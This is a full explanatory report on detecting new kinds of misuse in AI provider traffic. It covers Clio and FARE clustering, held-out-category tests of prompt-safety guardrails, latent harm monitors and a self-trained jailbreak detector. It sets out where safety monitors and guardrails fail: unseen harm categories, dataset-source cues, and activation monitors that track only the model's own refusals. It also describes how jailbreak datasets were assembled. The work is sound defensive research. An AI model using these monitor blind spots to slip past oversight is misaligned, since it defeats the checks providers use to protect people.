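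The gains were smaller on two sets of real payment records, in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. Yoon and colleagues took their labels from the earliest records and tested on the latest. SPADE beat a classifier trained only on the labelled records by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The gains may have been smaller because the frauds changed little over the period, or because honest customers changed their habits as well.

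Recent work has not settled how much unlabelled data helps. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 700,000 experiments with 36 algorithms and found that unlabelled data helped inconsistently, and much less than better labels did. They also found that specialised anomaly detectors performed best only when labels were extremely scarce. With more labels, or with data unlike the training data, general classifiers and models pretrained on many tabular datasets soon did better.

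Detectors that use no labelled anomalies keep an advantage when an anomaly has no precedent, according to *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). In its example, a supervised detector for sensor readings missed a downward drift because the training period contained no failure of that kind.

### From radio signals to conversations

The provider should give more weight to how Ye and colleagues measured their effects than to how large those effects were. After adding labels for a new harm, it should measure recall on each of the other harms separately, at the same false positive rate as before. It should be most careful when adding labels for harms that closely resemble ordinary use. Malware requests can look almost exactly like programming questions, and a classifier that learns to separate them might get worse at detecting a harm it had previously caught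 only because it looked unusual.

The provider's labels may also cover fewer kinds of anomaly than it realises. If staff label whatever the current detector ranks highest, most of the labels will be for anomalies the detector already finds. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) raises this problem for financial audits and says that nobody appears to have measured whether learning from such labels helps a detector find new kinds of anomaly or only more of the familiar kinds.

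The damage may be smaller in guardrails. Ye and colleagues used small networks with no pretraining, and each task defined normal narrowly, such as pictures of tops. A guardrail built on a pretrained language model already has some representation of stalking before anyone labels an example of fraud, and its training set contains many kinds of ordinary use. Wu and colleagues found small losses on unfamiliar illegal advertisements, which suggests that such models generalise better. Testing guardrails on held-out categories can check this directly.

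Ye and colleagues also never tested a novel benign class, a limitation that language pretraining doesn't remove. Their 5% false positive rate applies to familiar normal signals. Deep SVDD caught wide-band misuse because the misuse looked unlike normal use, and it might well have flagged a new, legal wide-band service just as often. The standard form of the task doesn't call for such a test either. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026), which concerns industrial defects, defines the test set as normal items plus unseen anomalies, with no unseen kind of normal item.

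## Grouping unlabelled activity for human review: FARE and Clio

A person can tell the stalkers from the families by reading the provider's conversations, but nobody can read several million of them. FARE, a research system for security data, and Clio, an internal tool at Anthropic, reduce the amount of reading by sorting unlabelled activity into groups. A reviewer then decides what each group is, and one decision can label a hundred conversations or accounts if the harm is common enough to form a group and the group contains little else.

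### How FARE combines clusterings with labels

*FARE* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step system for data in which a small share of items have labels and some classes have none.

FARE first runs three standard clustering algorithms 50 times each, with different settings, because each algorithm makes assumptions about the data that may be wrong. Cluster 3 in one run doesn't correspond to cluster 3 in another, so for each pair of items, FARE records a 1 if a run put them together and a 0 if it separated them. It treats the given labels as one more run, with no entry for pairs that include an unlabelled item.

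Next, a neural network turns each item into a point. If two points are a distance d apart, every run that put them together adds d² to the loss. Every run that separated them adds (α − d)², as long as d is smaller than a fixed radius α. Suppose that 75% of the runs put two unlabelled accounts together. The average loss for that pair is

0.75d² + 0.25(α − d)²,

which is smallest when d is a quarter of α. The more runs agree that two accounts belong together, the closer the network tries to place them.

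The last step is k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and moves each centre to the middle of its points. FARE tries several values of K and keeps the one that gives the best-separated clusters. K can exceed the number of labelled classes, so a class with no labels can get a cluster of its own.

### Malware and network attacks with classes missing

Liang and colleagues tested FARE on 270,000 Android programs (one harmless class and five malware families) and about 493,000 network records (normal traffic and eight kinds of attack). They removed every label from randomly chosen classes and kept labels for 1% of the items in the others. They compared FARE with two semi-supervised methods, MixMatch and Ladder, and an ordinary neural network trained on the labels. All three normally return only known classes, so Liang and colleagues added FARE's final clustering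 step to each to make the comparison fair.

The main score was adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when the clusters match the true classes exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. With labels for every class, all four methods scored about the same. When labels were missing for four of the six program classes or seven of the nine network classes, the competitors' scores fell by about half on average. FARE's score on the network records fell only from 0.97 to 0.83.

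The labels contributed less than this suggests. With three of the six program classes missing, FARE scored 0.75, and a version that used no labels scored 0.74. The gap was wider on the network records, where FARE scored 0.89 with four classes missing and the version without labels scored 0.78. With seven classes missing, FARE performed best when the labels had no more weight than any one of the 150 clusterings.

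FARE had trouble with rare classes even when every class had labelled examples. In the network data, where the three largest classes made up 98.5% of the records, it found six clusters instead of nine. The smallest attack type made up 0.2% of the data, about twenty times stalking's share of the provider's traffic. Each dataset also had only one harmless class, so a new cluster was nearly always an attack, whereas most of a provider's new clusters would be harmless.

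### Two thousand sessions at JD.com

The live test used a random sample of 200,000 active accounts at JD.com, a large online retailer. FARE grouped them using 264 features covering what they bought, what they paid and where the goods went. The company had confirmed 0.5% of the accounts as fraudulent after complaints, and it trusted another 0.1% because they belonged to business partners or VIP customers. The remaining 99.4% had no label.

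False alarms would have burdened customer service, so JD.com allowed action against a cluster only if at least 5% of its accounts were already confirmed frauds, ten times the share in the whole sample. The researchers ended 2,000 sign-in sessions on unlabelled accounts in the qualifying clusters. To get back in, users had to enter their password and a code sent to their registered phone. Fraudsters often buy accounts in bulk that are registered to the sellers' phones, so they know the passwords but can't receive the codes.

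| Within one month | Accounts that FARE detected | Trusted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the correct password | 39.3% | 30.9% |
| Of those, entered the correct code | 0% | 100% |

If each session belonged to a different account, about 790 detected accounts tried to return and all of them failed the test. The other 1,200 or so never took it. If even 1% of the 790 had belonged to honest customers with working phone numbers, about eight should have passed, so the false positive rate among the 790 was probably very low. However, the trusted accounts used for comparison may pass more often than ordinary customers would. Liang and colleagues note that legitimate users sometimes change their number without updating their profile, and VIPs and business partners may do so less than most. A random group of ordinary customers would have shown how many honest people fail.

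The researchers then read the activity logs of accounts that had failed. Some groups used coupons to buy in bulk, shared a delivery address and probably resold the goods. Others bought products, reviewed them favourably and returned them for a refund. Another group exploited products that JD.com had unknowingly priced too low, in some cases for weeks. JD.com did not let the researchers publish the number of accounts in each new kind of fraud.

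The 5% rule kept the test safe but excluded the most novel frauds. If nobody had complained about any account in a cluster, the cluster contained no confirmed fraud and JD.com left it alone, however suspicious it looked. JD.com found the pricing fraud because the accounts involved shared clusters with known frauds.

For routine use, Liang and colleagues suggest that analysts read a few typical items from each cluster. Analysts can also keep a known label when at least 90% of a cluster matches it, and treat other clusters as possibly new. They still have to decide whether a new cluster is harmful, and the researchers did not measure how long that takes or how often analysts get it right.

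### From conversations to clusters

FARE needs a list of numbers for each item, and the right numbers for a conversation are less obvious than those for a purchase. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, use a language model to decide what the clustering compares:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
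2. A second model turns each answer into a vector, and k-means groups similar vectors.
3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts browse as a tree or a map.

The question asked in the first step affects which conversations are grouped together. The stalkers and the families might share a cluster about location tracking if the provider asked for the topic, but they might separate if it asked what the user wanted to achieve and whether the other person had agreed. However, a stalker can pose as a worried relative, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends.

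To protect privacy in research, Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. The minimum sizes would also hide rare harms. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimums and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the pipeline on about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude's output on such material was evasive and partly because the categories overlapped.

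### What the classifiers missed and wrongly flagged

Clio helped Anthropic find some abuse that was invisible in any single conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was ordinary, but the accounts formed a coordinated spam network, which Anthropic removed. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* (2024), the network appeared on Clio's map as a cluster separate from the popular uses. Anthropic also found accounts that used an identical complex prompt to get sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude.

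To check its existing misuse classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. It then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags probably contained harm the classifiers had missed, and clusters with low ratings but many flags probably contained false positives.

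The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain personal details like those in attempts to track someone. Other false positives included the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and programming questions related to security. Platformer reports that Anthropic refined its classifiers after the Dungeons & Dragons finding.

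This is good evidence that clustering can reveal both kinds of error, which few novelty-detection methods attempt. The evidence that it can find new kinds of harm is weaker. Anthropic's policies already covered sexual content, spam and reselling, so its staff found new forms of harms they already knew about. The ratings also came from a language model, although they agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84).

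Outside researchers have adopted similar methods. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses embeddings, nested k-means and model-written descriptions to look for groups beyond its predefined categories of psychological harm. Its simulated scenarios all involved a crisis, so the researchers did not have to separate new harms from harmless activity.

### When one judgement covers a whole cluster

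In August 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and released the aggregate data from three outside groups' projects on collaboration, emotions and productivity, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some of the clusters contained policy violations, such as people seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic passes such findings to its safety staff. Research on other topics can therefore turn up misuse, but Anthropic does not report whether any of the misuse found was new.

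A cluster's title is a poor basis for judging whether the conversations in it are harmful. For example, a cluster of conversations about families setting up location sharing could easily get a title about covert surveillance. Anthropic explains in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the titles tend to "assume the worst", because the instructions to Claude favour catching harm over avoiding false alarms. Claude may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will do so even when there isn't one, so Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable".

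A cluster's contents may also be mixed, because small topics often share a cluster and a conversation about several topics goes into only one. Suppose a cluster about tracking relatives' phones contains 30 stalkers and 70 families. If the reviewer marks the cluster harmful, the classifier gets 70 false examples of harm, and if the reviewer marks it harmless, the classifier learns to let stalkers through. Reading a sample from the cluster would reveal the mixture, but staff would then have to label the conversations one by one or cluster them again with a better question. As of 2024, Anthropic took no automated action against accounts on the basis of clusters alone.

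### The cost of finding one harm

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, and assume about 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each. Stalking makes up one in 10,000 of the provider's conversations, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten examples, probably inside a cluster about something else. To find the 100 stalking conversations needed to fill one cluster, the provider would need to process a million conversations.

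Suppose reviewers cost $60 an hour, read 200 titles and descriptions an hour, and then spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 most suspicious clusters.

| Step | Quantity | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising and clustering | 1,000,000 conversations | – | $488 |
| Reading titles and descriptions | 10,000 clusters | 50 | $3,000 |
| Examining suspicious clusters | 200 clusters | 50 | $3,000 |
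| Total | | 100 | $6,488 |

If stalking is the only novel harm the reviewers find, finding it costs $6,488. If the same review finds four, each costs about $1,600. Reviewers reading conversations at random would need to read about 10,000, on average, to find the first stalker. At a minute each, that would take 167 hours and cost $10,000 for one example. Clustering is somewhat cheaper, but its larger advantage is that it gives reviewers about 100 training examples.

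A rarer harm, found in one conversation per million, would require a sample a hundred times as large, at a cost of about $650,000. The provider couldn't do this even with the money, because its 4 million conversations would contain only about four examples.

Filtering the traffic before clustering it can reduce how much reviewers have to read. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic clustered only conversations related to politics and voting. If a filter kept 1% of the provider's sample, including every stalking conversation in it, reviewers would have 100 clusters to read instead of 10,000. But someone would first have to suspect that location tracking was worth examining. Filtering with a novelty score like Sangfor's wouldn't require that suspicion, though it might remove a stalker's question that looks like ordinary programming.

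All these estimates assume that the stalking conversations end up in the same cluster. In practice, some might be grouped with questions about phone software and others with requests to find an address, and no cluster would look suspicious. Anthropic found that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so work done on one run is also hard to reuse. A provider could avoid repeating some of it by assigning new conversations to the old cluster centres, as FARE can, but a new harm would then join the nearest old cluster.

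### Harms that never form a cluster

Some of the most serious misuse comes from very few people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal whose system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For such cases, Anthropic also relies on other detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page.

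Another approach is to examine each account separately. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to summarise every interaction and then combine up to hundreds of summaries, usually from one user, into a report. The report rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions. If a human reviewer agrees that the potential harm looks serious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This method can detect a harm the first time it occurs because it doesn't require a second user to behave in the same way.

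The model is given a written list of harms and told to also flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm that was not on the list but is easy to recognise. Sumers and colleagues compared the model's harm ratings with reviewers' judgements but published no recall or precision figures, so it is unclear how often the method would catch a less obvious harm, such as a stalker posing as a worried relative, or how many innocent families it would flag.

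## Prompt-safety classifiers tested on harm categories removed from training

Testing a guardrail on a held-out harm category can show whether pretraining helps it recognise, for example, stalking requests when its labelled examples cover only fraud. To test whether unlabelled data also helps, researchers would have to include prompts from the held-out category in an unlabelled training set. So far, they have studied held-out harm categories and unlabelled training data in separate experiments.

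### Unlabelled prompts with no category missing

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, used FixMatch and two methods derived from it to train DeBERTa, a small language model, to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They knew of no earlier study that had tried semi-supervised learning on this task. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a public collection introduced in *WildGuard* (2024) and written mostly by GPT-4. Of about 77,000 training prompts, the researchers kept the labels on 200 or 2,000, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled.

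All three methods learn from confident pseudo-labels. MarginMatch also drops prompts whose pseudo-label has not had a clear lead over the alternative during training. MultiMatch trains three classifiers on a shared network, and each one learns mainly from prompts whose label the other two agree on.

FixMatch needs a heavily altered copy of each item, which is harder to make for text than for images. The standard method is back-translation, which translates a prompt into another language and back. Dinută and colleagues instead had two uncensored language models replace the harmful phrases with others that express the same intent and lightly paraphrase the rest. The table gives F1 on three test sets, averaged over three random choices of labelled prompts.

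| Labels | Method | WildGuardMix | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Labels only | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| 200 | MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 |
| 200 | MultiMatch, model rewrites | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 |
| 2,000 | Labels only | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| 2,000 | MultiMatch, back-translation | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| 2,000 | MultiMatch, model rewrites | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |
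| 77,000 | Labels only | 0.870 | – | – |

On WildGuardMix, adding unlabelled prompts to 2,000 labelled ones closed two thirds of the performance gap between training on 2,000 labels and training on 77,000. This is useful for a provider whose labels already cover the harms it cares about, because it can label fewer prompts.

Some of the gain probably came from the rewriting models rather than the unlabelled prompts. Those models presumably encode some information about which phrases are harmful, and the labels-only classifier did not use their rewrites. With back-translation and 200 labels, FixMatch scored 0.746 on WildGuardMix, no better than labels alone, and all three methods did worse than labels alone on Aegis 2.0.

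On the OpenAI moderation set with 2,000 labels, every combination of method and rewriting scored below the labels-only classifier's 0.659, and MultiMatch with model rewrites fell to 0.585. Dinută and colleagues suggest this happened because their model is small and because the unlabelled prompts, drawn from the same dataset as the labelled ones, added little variety.

The experiment also did not test class distribution mismatch, because it drew its labelled and unlabelled prompts from the same dataset. Copyright violations, one of the smaller harm categories, make up about 4% of WildGuardMix's synthetic harmful training prompts. A random sample of 100 harmful labels would include about four of them, and a sample of 1,000 about 40, so a category would end up with no labels only by chance.

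### Four harm topics removed from training

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, removed whole harm categories from training but used no unlabelled data. Their guardrail, LEG, is also built on DeBERTa and learns to classify a prompt as safe or unsafe and to mark the words that make it unsafe. They picked four of WildGuardMix's harm topics at random, deleted the training prompts on those topics and retrained LEG.

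The binary labels make this problem easier than the one in the image experiments. LEG can correctly label a prompt "unsafe" even if its category of harm was absent from training, whereas a classifier with only animal classes has no correct label for an aeroplane.

The table compares LEG's F1 with and without each topic in training. The last two columns show how many harmful prompts LEG flagged, calculated from the F1 scores.

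| Topic | Harmful test prompts | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed | Flagged, topic in training | Flagged, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 31 | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 | 14 |
| Disinformation | 44 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 60 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 | 48 |
| Violence and physical harm | 40 | 98.7 | 100 | 39 | 40 |

The conversion is possible because the topic test sets apparently contain no safe prompts. *WildGuard* counts the harmful test prompts by topic and lists the benign ones separately. Without safe prompts there can be no false positives, so precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall, R:

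F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R), so R = F1 ÷ (2 − F1).

For copyright with the topic removed from training, R is 0.622 ÷ 1.378, or 0.451, which corresponds to 14 of 31 prompts. All eight scores convert to whole numbers of prompts, which would be unlikely if the test sets also contained safe prompts.

Removing copyright from training cut recall on that topic from 77% to 45%. Islam and Surdeanu describe the score of 62.2 as still reasonable for an unseen topic, but at that recall the guardrail lets through more than half of the harmful prompts. As in the radio experiments, the average hides one large loss, since recall over all four topics fell only from 89% to 83%.

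These scores don't account for false positives, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would score 100 on all four topics. Islam and Surdeanu don't report a false positive rate for the version of LEG trained without those topics, so its high recall on violence and fraud could have come with more false positives than usual.

### How new the removed topics were

WildGuardMix has two categories for misinformation. Islam and Surdeanu removed "false or misleading information" from training but kept the 1,482 synthetic prompts for "material harm by misinformation". These categories differ mainly in whether the false claim causes concrete damage, so it isn't surprising that LEG still caught 43 of 44 disinformation prompts.

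The other high scores may have similar explanations. The training data still included cyberattacks and encouragement of unethical or unsafe actions, both of which are close to fraud and illegal activity. WildGuardMix also contains prompts written by human annotators, including one that asks the model to imagine a film star it would kill without getting caught, but the published topic counts cover only the synthetic prompts. If the human-written prompts have no topic label, removing the violence category would have left some violent prompts in training.

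Copyright is the best of the four as a stand-in for a novel harm because none of the remaining categories closely resembles it. However, its low score might have a second cause. WildGuardMix's benign training prompts include questions about copyright, such as whether a student may write a sequel to a favourite book. Benign prompts have no harm topic, so these questions probably stayed in training when the harmful copyright prompts were removed. LEG would then have seen copyright only in prompts labelled safe and could have learned that the subject itself is safe.

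The provider could easily make the same mistake. Its labelled programming questions may well include some about reading location data from a phone, all marked harmless, while its labelled data contains no examples of stalking.

The copyright result is also based on only 31 prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 45% recall runs from about 29% to 62%. Recall probably dropped, but the sample is too small to tell by how much.

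### False alarms on frightening words

Islam and Surdeanu report false positive rates only for versions of LEG trained on every topic. They measured these rates on XSTest, which tests whether safety systems overreact to alarming words. One of its harmless prompts asks how to kill a Python process. The *XSTest* page from AIMS, a Stanford research group, lists 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless and 200 are harmful.

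The table gives results for LEG's base version after training on three different datasets. Recall follows from the published F1 and false positive rate.

| Training data | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 40.0% | 90% |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 80% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 62% |

How often LEG flagged harmless prompts depended heavily on its training data. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 100 of the 250 harmless prompts, while the version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 14. The version trained on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, flagged almost as few as the WildGuardMix version but missed 38% of the harmful prompts.

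XSTest's harmless prompts are close to a known class for a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, so 5.6% is a poor estimate of how often a guardrail would flag novel benign activity. WildGuard's benign training data includes harmless requests, written by GPT-4, that might look alarming. These are organised by types taken from XSTest, such as figurative language, homonyms and safe targets. The 40.0% is probably nearer to the rate for an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt, although Aegis 2.0 differs from WildGuardMix in other ways, including how it defines harm.

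Labelled examples of a specific harmless activity can apparently prevent most false alarms on it. The provider could write or collect conversations in which families set up location sharing, but only after somebody noticed that families do this.

Training a guard on too narrow a range of harmless examples can make it score ordinary prompts as harmful. In one experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), all the harmless training examples were safe requests that contained a harm word. The guard then gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chat prompts a score near 1. Controlling false alarms required raising the threshold to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data solved the problem, and the XSTest figure was 6.8%.

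Even changing the source of the ordinary prompts caused problems. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers took harmless training prompts from one collection of chats and set the threshold on another, which was also harmless but unfamiliar to the guards. Every trained guard then needed a threshold above 0.99, and one did worse than the guard before any training.

### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

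LEG's three rows on XSTest are hard to rank because both columns differ from row to row. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) avoids this problem by holding the number of false alarms constant. The study covers 15 open language models and 38 monitors that check a model's internal activations for signs of harm.

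The test set contains 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. For each language model, Mishra and colleagues counted how many harmless prompts the model refused, typically about 24. They set every monitor's threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts, then compared how many harmful prompts each caught.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
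|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Word-counting classifier | 24% |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Simple classifier on internal activations, end of the request | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate guardrail | 40% |
| Latent Guard, an activation monitor, just before the reply | 44% |

The activation monitors had been almost perfect on prompts phrased like the training data, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The monitor that scored 44% mostly detects that the model is about to refuse or hedge, so it would tend to miss a novel harm that the model was willing to help with.

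These prompts express familiar harms in new words, so the recall figures are weak evidence of performance on new categories. The results on harmless prompts are more relevant. Mishra and colleagues trained some of the monitors on harmless requests that sound harmful, taken from tests similar to XSTest. When they set the threshold using only prompts with alarming words, one such monitor caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. At the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused only 4% of them. Training had shifted the monitor's false alarms from harmless prompts that sound harmful to harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

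A low false positive rate on families caring for a parent would therefore not guarantee a low rate on other benign users, such as novelists researching a crime. The provider would have to measure each new kind of benign activity separately, as it would each kind of harm.

### Cues from the source of the data

A held-out category test can be too easy if the removed category comes from the same source as the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations. AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin removed one whole dataset at a time from training and tested on it.

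Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. A gap remained on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, and several standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close it.

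LEG's test is open to the same objection. GPT-4 wrote WildGuardMix's synthetic harmful prompts from one set of instructions, for both removed and remaining topics, and many of the harmless ones from another. LEG could therefore have recognised some prompts on a removed topic from the way GPT-4 writes harmful requests, a clue that would be missing from requests written by real people. In *WildGuard*'s tests, leaving prompts from real users out of training lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, which suggests that classifiers need real examples to handle real traffic well.

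Other work from 2025 and 2026 comes close to a held-out category test without quite being one:

- *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) removed toxic text from the training of a moderation system that already handled spam and negative sentiment. The system adapted well to toxicity and did not get worse at the known categories. But the researchers had put a few labelled toxic examples in the model's prompt, so toxicity was no longer novel when they tested it.
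- *GuardSet-X* (2025) compared 19 guardrails on risks in eight fields, including finance and law. Many had F1 scores that varied widely between risk categories, which fits the idea that they handle unfamiliar harms badly. However, the guardrails had different training data, and the benchmark did not control which categories each had seen.

The result for Sangfor's guardrail is the closest to complete, because its training data lacked gambling facilitation and Ming and colleagues measured both recall and false positives before retraining it. Its recall was 43%, close to LEG's on copyright, and its false positive rate was 18%.

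Retraining then depended on labelled examples. Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples for each new threat, roughly half of them harmless. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Once somebody has identified a new harm, labelled examples of it therefore take little human work to produce, and unlabelled traffic is most valuable for finding the harm.

### A general notion of harm

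A classifier can recognise an unfamiliar harm if it has learned something that harms have in common. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for this shared element inside three language models. For each of 11 harm categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that match in topic and sentence form but differ in intent. One pair has a harmful question about how to copy a coworker's private files from a shared computer without their knowledge, and a harmless question about how to back up one's own files from it.

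The average difference between a model's activations on the harmful and harmless prompts gives a vector, v_c, for category c. A further set of pairs drawn from all the categories gives a general harm vector. Park and colleagues then subtracted the general part from each category's vector:

residual = v_c − (v_c · g)g,

where g is the general harm vector scaled to length 1. For example, if v_c has length 5 and its component along g is 4, the residual has length 3. A classifier that had learned only the general direction would respond to the 4 and miss the 3.

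To find out what the residuals represent, Park and colleagues added them to a model's activations while it processed a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. A residual containing only topic information should have made little difference. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence increased the number of "yes" answers most in all three models. The residual for privacy violations, a category that includes location tracking, had a smaller effect, and about half of the categories had little or none. The categories ranked very similarly across the models.

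These models represent harm partly as one general property and partly as several specific ones. The general part gives the provider some reason to hope that a classifier can detect harms missing from its training data. Because each pair shares a topic, the vector separates secretly copying someone's files from backing up one's own, and it separates stalkers' requests from families' requests in much the same way.

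The study doesn't show that the distinction applies to a harm the model has never learned to recognise. The general vector came from pairs in all 11 categories, with none held out, and Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model already refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. The strength of a category's residual also doesn't predict LEG's results in any obvious way. The hate, harassment and violence category had one of the strongest residuals, yet LEG caught every violent prompt when trained without the violence category. The two studies define their categories differently, which may explain some of this.

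*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) concludes that models use a shared mechanism to write harmful responses across harm types. Producing harmful text is a different task from detecting it, but the study's method for separating categories would improve a detection test. To study transfer from category X to category Y, the researchers kept only examples that belonged to X and not Y, and checked by hand that none from Y remained. They also removed examples of X from the Y test set. Under that rule, Islam and Surdeanu could not have counted disinformation as unseen while a second misinformation category stayed in training.

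### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a guardrail with labels for some harms, given it unlabelled data containing both novel harms and novel benign activity, and reported both error rates. The researchers could start from Dinută and colleagues' set-up and make three changes:

1. They would choose a harm and a harmless activity on the same subject, such as stalking and family location sharing. They would remove every labelled example of both but leave both in the unlabelled data.
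2. They would train three versions of the classifier: one on the labels alone, one with unlabelled data from which they had removed both novel groups, and one with the full unlabelled data. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the novel conversations.
3. They would set each version's threshold to flag 1% of known benign prompts, then report recall on the novel harm and the false positive rate on the novel benign activity.

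If recall on stalking prompts rose from 45% to 60% while the false positive rate on family prompts went from 5% to 6%, the unlabelled data would have helped. If the false positive rate rose to 20% instead, the classifier might only have become more likely to flag location tracking in general, and lowering the threshold might have raised recall as much.

The test would need far more prompts than LEG's. With 400 prompts in each novel group, the margin of error on each rate would be at most about five percentage points, compared with up to 18 points with 31 prompts. The researchers would also have to vary how common the novel groups are. If a group were as rare as stalking, at one in 10,000 prompts, an unlabelled set the size of WildGuardMix would contain about eight examples of it.

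The existing results allow a guess at how self-training on unlabelled data would turn out. Without copyright in training, LEG missed 17 of 31 copyright prompts. If it gave those wrong labels high confidence, self-training would add those prompts to the training set as harmless examples and make copyright violations harder to detect. Its pseudo-labels for violence would nearly all be correct, and retraining on them would do no damage. Unlabelled data might help most with the harms that a classifier already recognises. False alarms could also increase, since a classifier that flagged harmless XSTest prompts with high confidence would retrain on them as examples of harm.

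The main obstacle is that someone would first have to sort about 32,000 harmless training prompts by topic. WildGuardMix labels its synthetic harmful prompts by topic, but not most of its harmless ones.

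## Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels

If self-training helps most with harms that a classifier already recognises, it should cope well with attacks that change gradually. Jailbreaks can test this, because new wording may disguise a familiar request, such as one for malware. Self-training kept a jailbreak detector up to date through ten months of gradual change, but the detector missed most attacks of two unfamiliar kinds.

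### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. The benign requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came mainly from online forums, and the researchers simulated the other 3,000. They took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, drew ten for each day, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes, and inserted a different harmful request into each.

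The researchers trained a small language model to separate jailbreaks from benign requests, using human labels for the first month only. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In the self-training version, each week's detector labelled that week's prompts. The researchers then trained a new detector on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. A third version used human labels for every prompt.

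| Version | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Weekly retraining, own labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Weekly retraining, human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |

At the stricter threshold, self-training cut the number of missed jailbreaks from 42 in every 1,000 to three, and human labels did no better.

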